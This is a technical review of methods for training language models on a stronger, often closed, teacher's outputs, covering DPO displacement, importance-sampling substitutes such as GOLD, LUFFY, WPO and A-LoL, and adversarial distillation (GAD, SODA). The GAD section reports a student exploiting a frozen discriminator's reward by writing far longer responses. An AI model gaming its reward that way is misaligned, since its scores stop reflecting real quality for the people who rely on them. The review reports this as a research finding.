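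The models in this failure wrote their own response pairs, as the original DPO recipe recommends, and no closed teacher was involved. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models did not lower the refusal rate. But the two responses in each of those pairs also differed more clearly from each other, so this result doesn't show that other models' responses are safer. When Razin and colleagues kept the models' own responses but used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose. How distinct the two responses are therefore seems to matter more than who wrote them. A frontier model's response will usually differ clearly from a small model's, which should make displacement less likely. These experiments did not test that, so the evidence has to come from safety experiments in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses.

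Fisch and colleagues found a related effect in a simplified model that ignores word order. When the chosen and rejected responses are similar, DPO moves probability towards text that repeats the token most overrepresented in the chosen response. Asadi and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their version of RLHF, which penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as one in the data, the optimal solution gives the one in the data at most 37% of its reference probability, even if it was the chosen response. This condition is easy to meet because a data set usually has only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt.

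### Remedies that don't need the teacher's probabilities

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation or HyPO, restores the missing KL penalty. It applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs and also has the student write fresh responses, which need no labels. The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The developer can read both distributions in the penalty, so they can compute it even when the teacher is closed. In the example with A, B and C, a very small $\lambda$ would break the tie in favour of a student that gives C a probability of about 0.11, close to the reference model's 0.10.

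On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. The gain on general chat was less clear. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mix of closed and open-weight teachers. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat test, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. A drawback of HyPO is that the student has to generate text throughout training.

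C2-DPO avoids that cost by limiting how much probability can leave a pair. One version asks the student to keep the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses at its reference value, which in the A, B and C example selects the student that leaves C at 0.10. The version that did best in Asadi and colleagues' tests instead adds a penalty on the logarithms of $\rho_\theta$, the student's probability divided by the reference model's:

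$$\lambda\,\big(\log\rho_\theta(y_w) + \log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)^2$$

If both responses lose probability, both logarithms are negative and the penalty grows. DPO already computes these numbers, so the penalty adds little computation. C2-DPO beat DPO on UltraFeedback with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both this penalty and HyPO's keep the probability the student assigns to C near the reference model's, but neither indicates whether C is a good response.

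Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. They train it on the preference pairs, then train the student so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in the reward model's scores:

$$\left(\Delta r - \beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_1)}{\rho_\theta(y_2)}\right)^2$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score for $y_1$ minus its score for $y_2$.

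The reward model's scores are finite, so training no longer pushes the student's probability of a rejected response all the way to zero. The reward model can also score unlabelled responses, so a developer can add text from other sources to improve coverage. The guarantee that this method recovers the RLHF optimum still requires a correct reward and data that cover every possible response.

In a summarisation test with Google's PaLM 2-XS as the student, Fisch and colleagues deliberately biased the data towards shorter or longer summaries. Distilling from a reward model beat DPO whenever at least half the pairs favoured the shorter summary, which was the harder case in their setup. On an unbiased set of conversations, a model distilled from several reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, slightly more often than one trained with DPO (64.2%).

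All three remedies address missing coverage or displacement, but none corrects labels that only indicate who wrote each response. A reward model trained on such pairs would also learn to score responses by how closely they resemble the teacher's. A larger $\beta$ reduces the overshoot. Using a judge that sometimes prefers the student's response would change what the reward measures.

A more direct way to improve coverage is to collect new pairs as the student changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that on-policy DPO and on-policy reward distillation outperformed their off-policy versions and improved steadily, while existing methods could get worse with more rounds of training. This approach doesn't need the teacher's probabilities either, but it requires judging the student's new responses in every round.

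## Why do off-policy corrections fail, and what is used in their place?

Reinforcement learning raises the student's probability of writing responses that score well, but the update is derived for responses the student wrote itself. When a teacher wrote them, the standard correction is importance sampling, which weights each response by the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. Closed services hide the teacher's probability, so the ratio can't be computed. The correction often fails with open teachers too, because the ratio becomes very unstable over a few hundred tokens. Developers therefore replace the teacher's probability with another quantity, and most of the resulting methods are closer to selective imitation than to a correction.

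### Where the hidden probability enters

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of a response. The developer wants to know the student's average score but has only responses drawn from $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(x,y)\,r(x,y)]$$

The importance weight $w = \pi_\theta/\mu$ is the student's probability of giving a response divided by the teacher's. Suppose a teacher answers "Yes" 80% of the time and the student 50% of the time, and only "Yes" earns a point. The teacher's answers average 0.8 points. Multiplying the score of each "Yes" by 0.5/0.8 lowers the average to 0.5, which is the student's average score. The method works only if $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that the student might write and that earns points.

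The same weight corrects the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The losses for supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't include this weight. It appears when a developer uses another model's responses to raise the student's own expected score.

### What happens over 200 tokens

A response's weight is the product of its token ratios. Take a stored reply of 200 tokens, where the student gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6:

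$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.6}\right)^{200} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-16}$$

Even when the student and teacher differ only slightly on each token, the correct weight for a typical long reply is close to zero. Correct weights average 1 over the teacher's replies, so a few rare replies must have enormous weights to make up for the many tiny ones. Suppose there are two possible tokens at every position, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the teacher and 0.5 each under the student. A typical 200-token reply then has a weight of about 0.02, and the variance of the weights is about 3,500. With these weights, 200,000 teacher replies would be about as informative as 57 of the student's own. At 1,000 tokens, the variance exceeds $10^{17}$.

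Experiments outside language show the same growth. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) tested how well importance sampling predicts a pole-balancing controller's performance when the true behaviour distribution is known. The typical error was 2.9 when runs lasted about 23 steps and 194.5 when they lasted about 190, although the controllers also differed between the two settings.

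Language-model developers usually drop the whole-response weight and multiply each token's update by that token's ratio alone. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that this approximation is biased and that its classical guarantees require the two distributions to be close. This per-token method optimises the student's choice of next token after text that the teacher wrote, so the student still gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

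Token ratios can also cause problems. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained open Llama models on stored correct solutions to hard problems. They rejected the whole-response weight for its "prohibitive variance" and used limited token weights instead. Some of these were as small as 0.001, and the gradient still spiked. Problems can arise even with the student's own responses. In *Advantage Matching* (2026), the average whole-response weight drifted away from 1 even though the responses came from the model in training, run in a separate program, vLLM.

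An estimated denominator adds a second source of error. If the estimate of the teacher's probability is 2% too high at each of 200 tokens, the weight comes out too small by a factor of

$$1.02^{200} \approx 52$$

Forward KL can't be negative, so a surrogate teacher's log-probabilities on fresh teacher text are too low on average, which inflates the typical weight. If the errors were independent and went in both directions, they would mostly cancel and leave the weight off by a factor of about 1.3.

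*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* proves a general limit. If each estimated probability is within a fraction $\delta$ of the truth, the final estimate can be wrong by up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\delta}\right)^{H} - 1$$

times its value after $H$ steps. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $H = 200$, that is about 56 times. An accompanying example shows that the exponential growth really can occur.

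### GOLD: every stored example is equally likely

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, faced the same problem with human writers, whose probabilities nobody can read either. They trained models to summarise, translate and write questions using only stored human examples. Their method, GOLD, uses token ratios and assumes that each of the $N$ stored examples had a probability of $1/N$ and everything else had none. The denominator is then the same for every example and drops out. What remains is the student's own probability for each token, so the update is

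$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^i_t \mid x^i, y^i_{<t})\;Q^i_t\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^i_t \mid x^i, y^i_{<t})$$

where $Q^i_t$ is the reward for the rest of example $i$.

Multiplying the gradient of a token's log-probability by its probability gives the gradient of the probability itself. If every example has the same reward, GOLD therefore maximises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas supervised fine-tuning maximises the sum of their logarithms. Where writers choose one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the ideal student under fine-tuning copies those proportions, while the ideal student under GOLD always writes the more common word.

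The results fit this analysis. On question generation, the best version of GOLD raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human references, from 14.2 to 16.1. Perplexity on held-out human text rose from 29 to 158, so the model wrote better questions but became much worse at predicting the range of questions people write. Pang and He wanted that trade because they cared more about the quality of each output than about covering every possible one.

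*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) adapted GOLD to use one reward per response and trained a chatbot on popular Reddit replies. About 41% of the three-word sequences in its output were distinct, compared with 63% for a chatbot trained by plain imitation.

GOLD's assumption does little harm in translation or summarisation, where one good answer is enough, but it causes problems when the student needs to match how often the teacher gives each answer. For example, if a closed teacher refuses a borderline request 30% of the time, GOLD with equal rewards pushes the student towards never refusing it.

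### LUFFY: the teacher's probability is always 1

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY, a method that adds a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose probabilities were available in principle. The researchers set the teacher's probability to 1 anyway, to save computation, avoid mismatched tokenisers and make ready-made data sets easy to use. The same method would run unchanged on a closed teacher's solutions.

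For each problem, the student writes seven solutions and R1 supplies one. A program gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each solution's advantage is its score minus the average of the eight. If all seven student solutions fail, R1's correct solution has an advantage of 0.875, but if six succeed, its advantage is only 0.125. The student therefore imitates R1 mostly on problems it can't yet solve.

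With a denominator of 1, the weight on each of R1's tokens is the student's own probability $p$ for it, as in GOLD. In early runs the student's output quickly lost variety because it reinforced the tokens it already favoured and ignored unfamiliar ones. Yan and colleagues fixed this by replacing $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + 0.1}$$

The multiplier on the gradient of $\log p$ is then $0.1\,p/(p+0.1)^2$, which is largest when $p$ is 0.1.

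| Student's probability for the teacher's token | Multiplier in supervised fine-tuning | Multiplier with a denominator of 1 | Multiplier after reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

For the teacher's solutions, LUFFY therefore maximises the sum of $f(p)$ over tokens, multiplied by the advantage. In the example where the teacher writes two words 60% and 40% of the time, the ideal student under this objective alone writes them about 56% and 44% of the time. These frequencies are far closer to the teacher's than those of GOLD's ideal student, which helps to explain why reshaping preserved variety.

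LUFFY also drops clipping, which normally stops an update from exploiting a ratio that has moved outside a narrow band around 1. Yan and colleagues removed it for R1's tokens because a denominator of 1 makes the band lopsided, and for the student's own tokens to allow larger changes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems:

| Training method | Average score on six mathematics tests |
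|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 45.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on R1's solutions | 44.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 |
| R1's solutions added with a denominator of 1 | 44.4 |
| The same, with reshaping | 47.8 |
| The same, with reshaping and less clipping (LUFFY) | 50.1 |

The constant alone did slightly worse than training without a teacher, so the gain depends on the later changes. LUFFY's widely quoted gains of 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 points in other subjects are measured against the best earlier reinforcement-learning models. The gains were 4.6 and 0.5 points over the team's own training run without a teacher, which is a fairer comparison because it used the same problems and rewards. LUFFY also helped a Llama model learn from hard problems on which ordinary reinforcement learning failed completely. All the student models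 had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Does LUFFY keep its guarantee?

Yan and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for importance-weighted training, which they say holds for any well-defined distribution. They also say the guarantee still holds when the teacher's probability is set to 1. But giving every possible response a probability of 1 doesn't produce a well-defined distribution, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1.

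The constant would fit a deterministic teacher that always writes exactly the stored solution. But importance sampling couldn't recover the student's expected score from that teacher's solutions, because the teacher gives zero probability to everything else the student might write.

The theorem concerns how fast the gradient shrinks. After $K$ updates, with weights between $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$, it states that

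$$\min_{k<K}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)\,L\,\overline{w}}{K\,\underline{w}}}$$

Here $J$ is the objective, $J_0$ and $J^*$ are its starting and best values, and $L$ and $\sigma$ limit how sharply it can change. The proof uses the upper and lower bounds on the weights, but not their definition as the student's probability divided by the teacher's. It therefore still holds when a constant replaces the denominator, but it doesn't show that the correction is right.

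Even those bounds are in doubt. The theorem assumes that clipping keeps the weights above $\underline{w}$, but LUFFY doesn't clip the weights on the teacher's tokens. If the student gives one of these tokens a probability of one in a million, the right-hand side is at least 1,000 times larger than with equal weights.

The proof also treats the weight as if it didn't depend on which response was drawn. Suppose one stored response pulls a parameter towards +1 and another pulls it towards −1, each in proportion to the distance. The average objective has its optimum at 0. With fixed weights of 1 and 0.5, training that starts at +1 settles near 1/3, where the objective's gradient isn't zero. The weights are bounded, so the theorem implies, wrongly, that the gradient will vanish.

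If the advantages stayed fixed, standard optimisation theory could still show that training settles at a stationary point of LUFFY's reshaped imitation objective. That guarantee wouldn't extend to the student's expected score.

A single token shows how much information the constant discards. Suppose the student gives it a probability of 0.09:

| Teacher's probability | True ratio | Ratio with a denominator of 1 | After reshaping |
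|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The plain constant is nearly right when the teacher was almost certain, as in the middle of a word or a routine calculation, but it is ten times too small when the teacher picked one of many possible continuations. Reshaping can't correct this because $f$ also depends only on the student's probability. The error may not matter much for a mathematics solution with a checked answer, since the developer wants the student to learn a valid method, not how often R1 uses it. For opinions or refusals, using the constant means treating a choice the teacher narrowly made as if it were certain.

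### Other denominators, and the instability they leave

*RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three denominators on the same external solutions. The solutions apparently came from R1, as in LUFFY, since the two papers' baseline scores match. The average score was 41.7 with the probability from a recent copy of the student, 44.6 with a constant 1, and 47.5 with the paper's own estimate of the teacher, an equal mix of the recent student and uniform random text. The full method, which also blends two sources in the denominator and gives extra weight to unfamiliar tokens, reached 53.4.

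The estimate that Dong and colleagues call optimal is optimal only if the teacher is assumed equally likely to be a copy of the student or a source of random text. It uses nothing the teacher wrote. If the student has barely changed since the last copy, the estimated ratio is close to 2 for all but extremely unlikely tokens, while the ratio to the copy is close to 1. The difference of almost six points is therefore more likely to come from the size of the updates or the handling of rare tokens than from a better estimate of the teacher's probabilities.

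Several later groups found LUFFY unstable. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), reproductions often scored below ordinary reinforcement learning and collapsed partway through training, which the paper attributes to the gap between teacher and student. *RePO* (2026) attributes the instability to the forced conversion of the teacher's tokens into the student's vocabulary. *MOER* (2026) points to the missing clipping on the student's own tokens. In MOER's experiments, LUFFY was unstable late in training at its default settings, and it collapsed much earlier when each batch of responses was used for four updates instead of two.

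All three papers propose competing methods, so their writers had a reason to look for faults. *MOER* gives the most specific explanation, which is that reusing a batch makes the student's ratios drift further and nothing then limits them. This also fits Yan and colleagues' own results, in which removing clipping added 2.3 points at the default settings. Less clipping seems to speed up learning but leave a smaller margin for error.

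### WPO: weight pairs by the student's probability

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, applied a similar idea to preference pairs. They imagine the current student writing two responses to a prompt again and again, and keeping only the pairs that already have a label in the data set. A pair would then turn up in proportion to the student's probability for both responses. WPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$, where

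$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The weight is the geometric mean of the probabilities the student gives the response's tokens. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.5 at every token gets a weight of 0.5, instead of the product of the probabilities, which is about $10^{-60}$. A further adjustment divides each token's probability by what the student would typically give a token it sampled itself, so that the student's own responses get weights near 1.

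Like GOLD, the imagined procedure behind WPO treats the stored pairs as a fixed list in which each pair counts once. But the list contains more of the kinds of response that the teacher writes often, so WPO favours responses that are common for both teacher and student, whereas true on-policy training would depend on the student alone.

Trained on UltraFeedback's mix of closed and open-weight responses, Mistral 7B reached a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO. These are averages over five runs. Scores on MT-Bench hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from weighting the rejected response, and weighting only the chosen one usually did worse than DPO.

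If the labels are accurate and the student can match the judge's preference on every pair, any positive weights leave DPO's best solution unchanged, so WPO is harmless. If the student can't match them all, the weights determine which pairs it fits best. Focusing on mistakes the student makes is then sensible for everyday chat but riskier for safety data, because a harmful response that the student rarely writes gets little weight even if an attacker could draw it out. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, and UltraFeedback doesn't cover safety. They also acknowledge that WPO doesn't close the gap with on-policy training.

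### A-LoL: a reference model stands in for the teacher

Advantage-based offline methods use a local model's probability as the denominator. In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti and colleagues first fine-tuned a reference model on the stored responses, then started the student as a copy of it. Their method, A-LoL, estimates the reference model's expected reward on each prompt and subtracts it from the stored response's reward to get the advantage. It discards responses with a negative advantage and imitates the rest in proportion to their advantage and the ratio

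$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

clipped to a narrow band around 1.

The ratio of the student's probability to the reference model's would be a true importance weight only if the reference model had the same distribution as the model that wrote the data. In the main experiment, a closed 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model wrote the data, and the reference model was LLaMA 7B. The student also starts as LLaMA 7B, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 for every response, however much LLaMA 7B differs from the Anthropic model. If training raises each token's probability by 1%, the ratio for a 200-token response reaches 7.3 and clipping cuts it back. The clipped ratio limits how far the student moves from its starting point.

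Most of A-LoL's improvement over plain imitation came from choosing better responses. On conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness, a separate reward model scored plain imitation at 51.9 on average, A-LoL with the weight fixed at 1 at 56.4, and A-LoL with the ratio at 57.3. A version with a separate ratio for each token scored 57.6 and wrote more varied text. DPO scored 58.6, but its responses were longer and less varied.

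A-LoL is fairly safe when the reward is reliable, because a wrong denominator can change each response's influence only within the clipping band. A bad reward model is more dangerous because its scores determine which responses are kept. The ratio measures change from the reference model, so calling it a correction for the teacher's distribution would be misleading.

### Can the data supply the missing denominator?

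*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, generally recommends estimating an unknown behaviour distribution from the data and using the estimate as the denominator. This can even work better than using the true distribution. Suppose a system picks A or B with equal probability, only A earns a point, and ten draws happen to contain seven As. To evaluate another system with the same 50% chance of choosing A, the true weights are all 1 and give an estimate of 0.7. If the developer instead uses the observed frequency of 0.7 for A, each A gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, which corrects for the chance excess of As and gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, the correct value.

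In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found this improvement in small grid worlds and simulated robots. They prove that the estimate approaches the right answer as data grows if the family of models they fit contains the true behaviour distribution. The estimate is biased in small samples, and a model that is too flexible can overfit.

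Overfitting is extreme with language data. If the data set holds one long reply per prompt, the observed frequency of that reply is 1, and so is the frequency of each token given the tokens before it. Estimating the teacher's probabilities by counting therefore gives 1 everywhere, the same constant LUFFY uses. The correction worked for A and B because both outcomes occurred several times, but long replies almost never repeat. A neural network can generalise between replies, but it is then another surrogate teacher.

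Research on unknown propensities (the chances that a past decision-maker would choose each option) offers two main remedies:

- **Limit the weights.** *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) estimates the propensities by logistic regression and caps the weights, because a very small estimate in the denominator would otherwise dominate the result. Capping reduces the variance but adds bias.
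- **Add a reward model.** The method in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) estimates both the propensities and the expected reward, and is right in the long run if either model is.

*Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (2020) covers data from several sources, such as a closed service with routers and fallbacks would produce. It proves that using estimated propensities can be as efficient as using known ones, provided that the estimates improve fast enough and one divided by the propensity stays below a fixed limit. Such a limit is realistic for a choice between a few medical treatments or a teacher's decision to refuse or comply, but for a 200-token reply it would have to be around $10^{61}$. A reliable reward model helps more, but a developer who has one can score the student's own replies without using the teacher's probability.

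### Keeping the denominator known

Some methods use the teacher's text without needing its probability. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) describes giving the student a hint when all its attempts at a problem fail, then training it to find the resulting correct solutions without the hint. The student wrote those solutions, so the denominator of each importance weight is the student's own probability with the hint in the prompt, which the developer can read. The weights can therefore be calculated instead of guessed, though they can still be unstable for long solutions.

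PrefixRL, from Setlur and colleagues, places the beginning of a correct stored solution in the prompt and trains the student only on its own continuation. The stored tokens never enter the gradient, so they need no importance weight. Mixing these prefixed problems with ordinary ones provably leaves the best student unchanged if the stored solutions are correct and some student could reproduce them. On hard problems, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the computation of the best alternative, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Most of the stored solutions came from the student's own starting model, but solutions from Qwen3-4B, an open model of another family, worked about as well.

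PrefixRL needs only text and an automatic way to check answers, so a developer could try it with a closed teacher. But the prefix has to reveal a useful step, and closed services that hide their reasoning may return too little of the solution for that.

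## How can a student be corrected on its own outputs when the teacher cannot score them?

A developer with an open teacher can use it to score every token that the student writes, so training can correct the student's own mistakes. A closed service doesn't return those scores. Developers instead use a discriminator that learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, written feedback from the teacher, or the student's own grading of its responses against a teacher's example. These methods often beat plain imitation on tests of helpfulness, mathematics or code, but none of the papers behind them measures safety.

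### Token scores from an open teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt and the developer then runs the teacher over that answer to read the probability it gives each token. The teacher writes nothing. The training signal for token $t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely at that point. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is +0.47. The sum of these signals over an answer, averaged over the student's answers, equals minus the reverse KL divergence. A 200-token answer provides 200 corrections, all at points that the student reaches.

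*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of on-policy distillation with an open teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a 4-billion-parameter student. On average across four sets of competition mathematics problems, the student solved 15.6% before training, 17.3% after imitating the teacher's stored answers and 32.8% after on-policy distillation. The teacher solved 56.5%.

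The developer runs the student on its own machines, so it has the student's answers and probabilities. The only thing missing is $\log \pi_T$, the teacher's log-probability for the words the student wrote, which a closed service doesn't return.

### How generative adversarial distillation works

Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who collected the GPT-5-Chat replies, replaced the missing term with a learned score. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD, November 2025), trains the student to write responses that resemble GPT-5-Chat's and trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two apart. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that turns its final hidden state into a single number, $D(x,y)$.

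Training makes three passes over the 200,000 stored GPT-5-Chat replies. The first is a warm-up, in which the student imitates the replies while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's reply $y_T$ above the student's reply $y_S$. The discriminator's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from preference training:

$$L_D = -\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_T) - D(x,y_S)\big)$$

Imitation then stops and reinforcement learning takes over. For each prompt, the student writes eight responses and the discriminator scores them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that compares several responses to the same prompt, turns each score into an advantage:

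$$A_i = \frac{D(x,y_i) - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the eight scores. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The discriminator then takes its own training step, with each of the eight responses paired with the same stored teacher reply. GPT-5-Chat generates no new replies during training. A run with a 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

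### Why an ideal discriminator gives the reverse-KL gradient

With unlimited data and a flexible enough discriminator, the loss is lowest when

$$D^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for any finite set of responses that both models give some probability. The algebra is the same as for preference pairs whose labels only record the author.

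The student's update treats the discriminator as fixed and raises its average score. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D^*(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

The constant $c(x)$ drops out because the student's probabilities add up to one, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the student's own responses. The student therefore moves in the direction that reduces reverse KL fastest, without access to the teacher's probabilities. The correction is coarser than with an open teacher because each response gets one score instead of one per token.

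This holds for one update at a time, because the score depends on the current student. Suppose a teacher and student have only three possible responses, and the discriminator is ideal (with $c(x)$ set to zero):

| Response | Teacher | Student at first | Score | Student later | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | +0.69 | 40% | −0.69 |
| B | 50% | 40% | +0.22 | 40% | +0.22 |
| C | 30% | 50% | −0.51 | 20% | +0.41 |

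At first, A earns the highest score because the student writes it too rarely. If the developer froze the discriminator at this point, the student could maximise its reward by always writing A. A retrained discriminator gives A a lower score once the student overuses it.

When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. This did not happen over thousands of steps when the discriminator was continually retrained. In their small experiment with ten possible outcomes, the GAD student concentrated on outcomes near a reachable peak of the teacher's distribution, as a student minimizing reverse KL would.

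As the student approaches the teacher, the exact reverse-KL gradient shrinks to zero, but GRPO keeps the advantages the same size by dividing by the standard deviation. When the eight responses are almost equally good, small errors in the discriminator therefore still produce full-sized updates. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies this conversion of scores into advantages as the method's main difficulty.

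### What breaks when the discriminator is imperfect

The same long reply almost never appears twice, so a real discriminator has to generalise from features of the text, and any feature that separates the two models lowers its loss. If the teacher often uses a phrase that the student never does, the discriminator can tell them apart by looking for that phrase. The gap between teacher and student scores then grows, but the student learns only from score differences among its own eight responses, which may have little to do with quality.

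The warm-up reduces this risk by starting the two networks at a similar level. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without the student's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Plain imitation scored 49.2. Using a discriminator twice the student's size didn't help, with a score of 50.5.

GAD seems to work less well on mathematics. When Hong and colleagues ran it with the closed teacher GPT-5.2-chat, their student improved only from 24.2% to 27.5% on AIME 2024. The student reached 62.5% when the same teacher graded each answer with a single number. They suggest that the student started so far behind the teacher that the discriminator could tell their answers apart too easily. They were testing GAD as a rival to their own method, but their explanation fits the warm-up results.

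The discriminator can also forget a mistake that the student briefly stops making, and may then not penalise its return. Ma and colleagues at Meta found that GAD's discriminator fell below chance at six points in one run, scoring the student's responses above the teacher's more often than not. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from roughly the last 16 steps, which reduced these dips to one. The ideal score then compares the teacher with a mixture of the current and recent student, so the update no longer follows reverse KL exactly. However, the reward is steadier, and average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD.

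### How much did GAD improve the students?

GPT-4o graded the students by writing its own reference answer, then rating both answers from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o. If the reference gets an 8, a score of 50.6 means the student got about 8.2, and 52.1 means about 8.7. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B on held-out prompts from the training collection and on Dolly, a set of instructions not used in training.

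| Model | Held-out prompts | Average length in tokens | Dolly | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (closed teacher) | 51.7 | 329 | 49.8 | 149 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 322 | 49.1 | 202 |
| Student after imitation | 50.6 | 319 | 48.2 | 151 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 | 50.4 | 263 |

GAD improved on both sets, unlike imitation. A student that scores above its teacher isn't necessarily better, because GPT-4o was instructed to consider level of detail when grading, which may favor longer responses. The GAD student's responses were a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's on the held-out prompts and 77% longer on Dolly. Length may also explain part of imitation's loss on Dolly, where it made the student's responses a quarter shorter. The GAD student's extra length is a sign that the discriminator was not ideal, since an ideal one would give low scores to long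 responses that the student writes more often than the teacher.

Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose which checkpoint to report, subject to a limit on length, so the judge affected both the selection and the result. Human raters gave GAD some independent support. They preferred its responses to those of the original and imitation-trained models more than half the time in almost every comparison, and preferred the other model's less than 30% of the time.

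GAD probably beats imitation for chat, but the margin depends on the student and the judge. Averaged over four prompt sets, its lead for Qwen2.5-7B was about 1.7 points in the original paper. When Ma and colleagues retrained the same student on the same GPT-5-Chat replies, the lead was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points under three open-weight judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.1 to 2.4 points, compared with 1.0 originally.

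GAD also worked with an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B, whose tokeniser didn't match those of the two Llama students. It beat imitation in seven of eight comparisons.

### SODA: one snapshot of the student

SODA still contrasts the teacher's responses with the student's, but without a discriminator or reinforcement learning. It trains the student with DPO, using GPT-5-Chat's replies as the chosen responses and replies collected once from the student before training as the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues call this semi on-policy because the rejected replies come from the student, but not from its current version.

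Collecting the snapshot took under 30 minutes on four GPUs. Training a 7-billion-parameter student with SODA then took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 40 hours for GAD, and used 27% less memory per GPU. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and prompt set, by 0.9 points on average.

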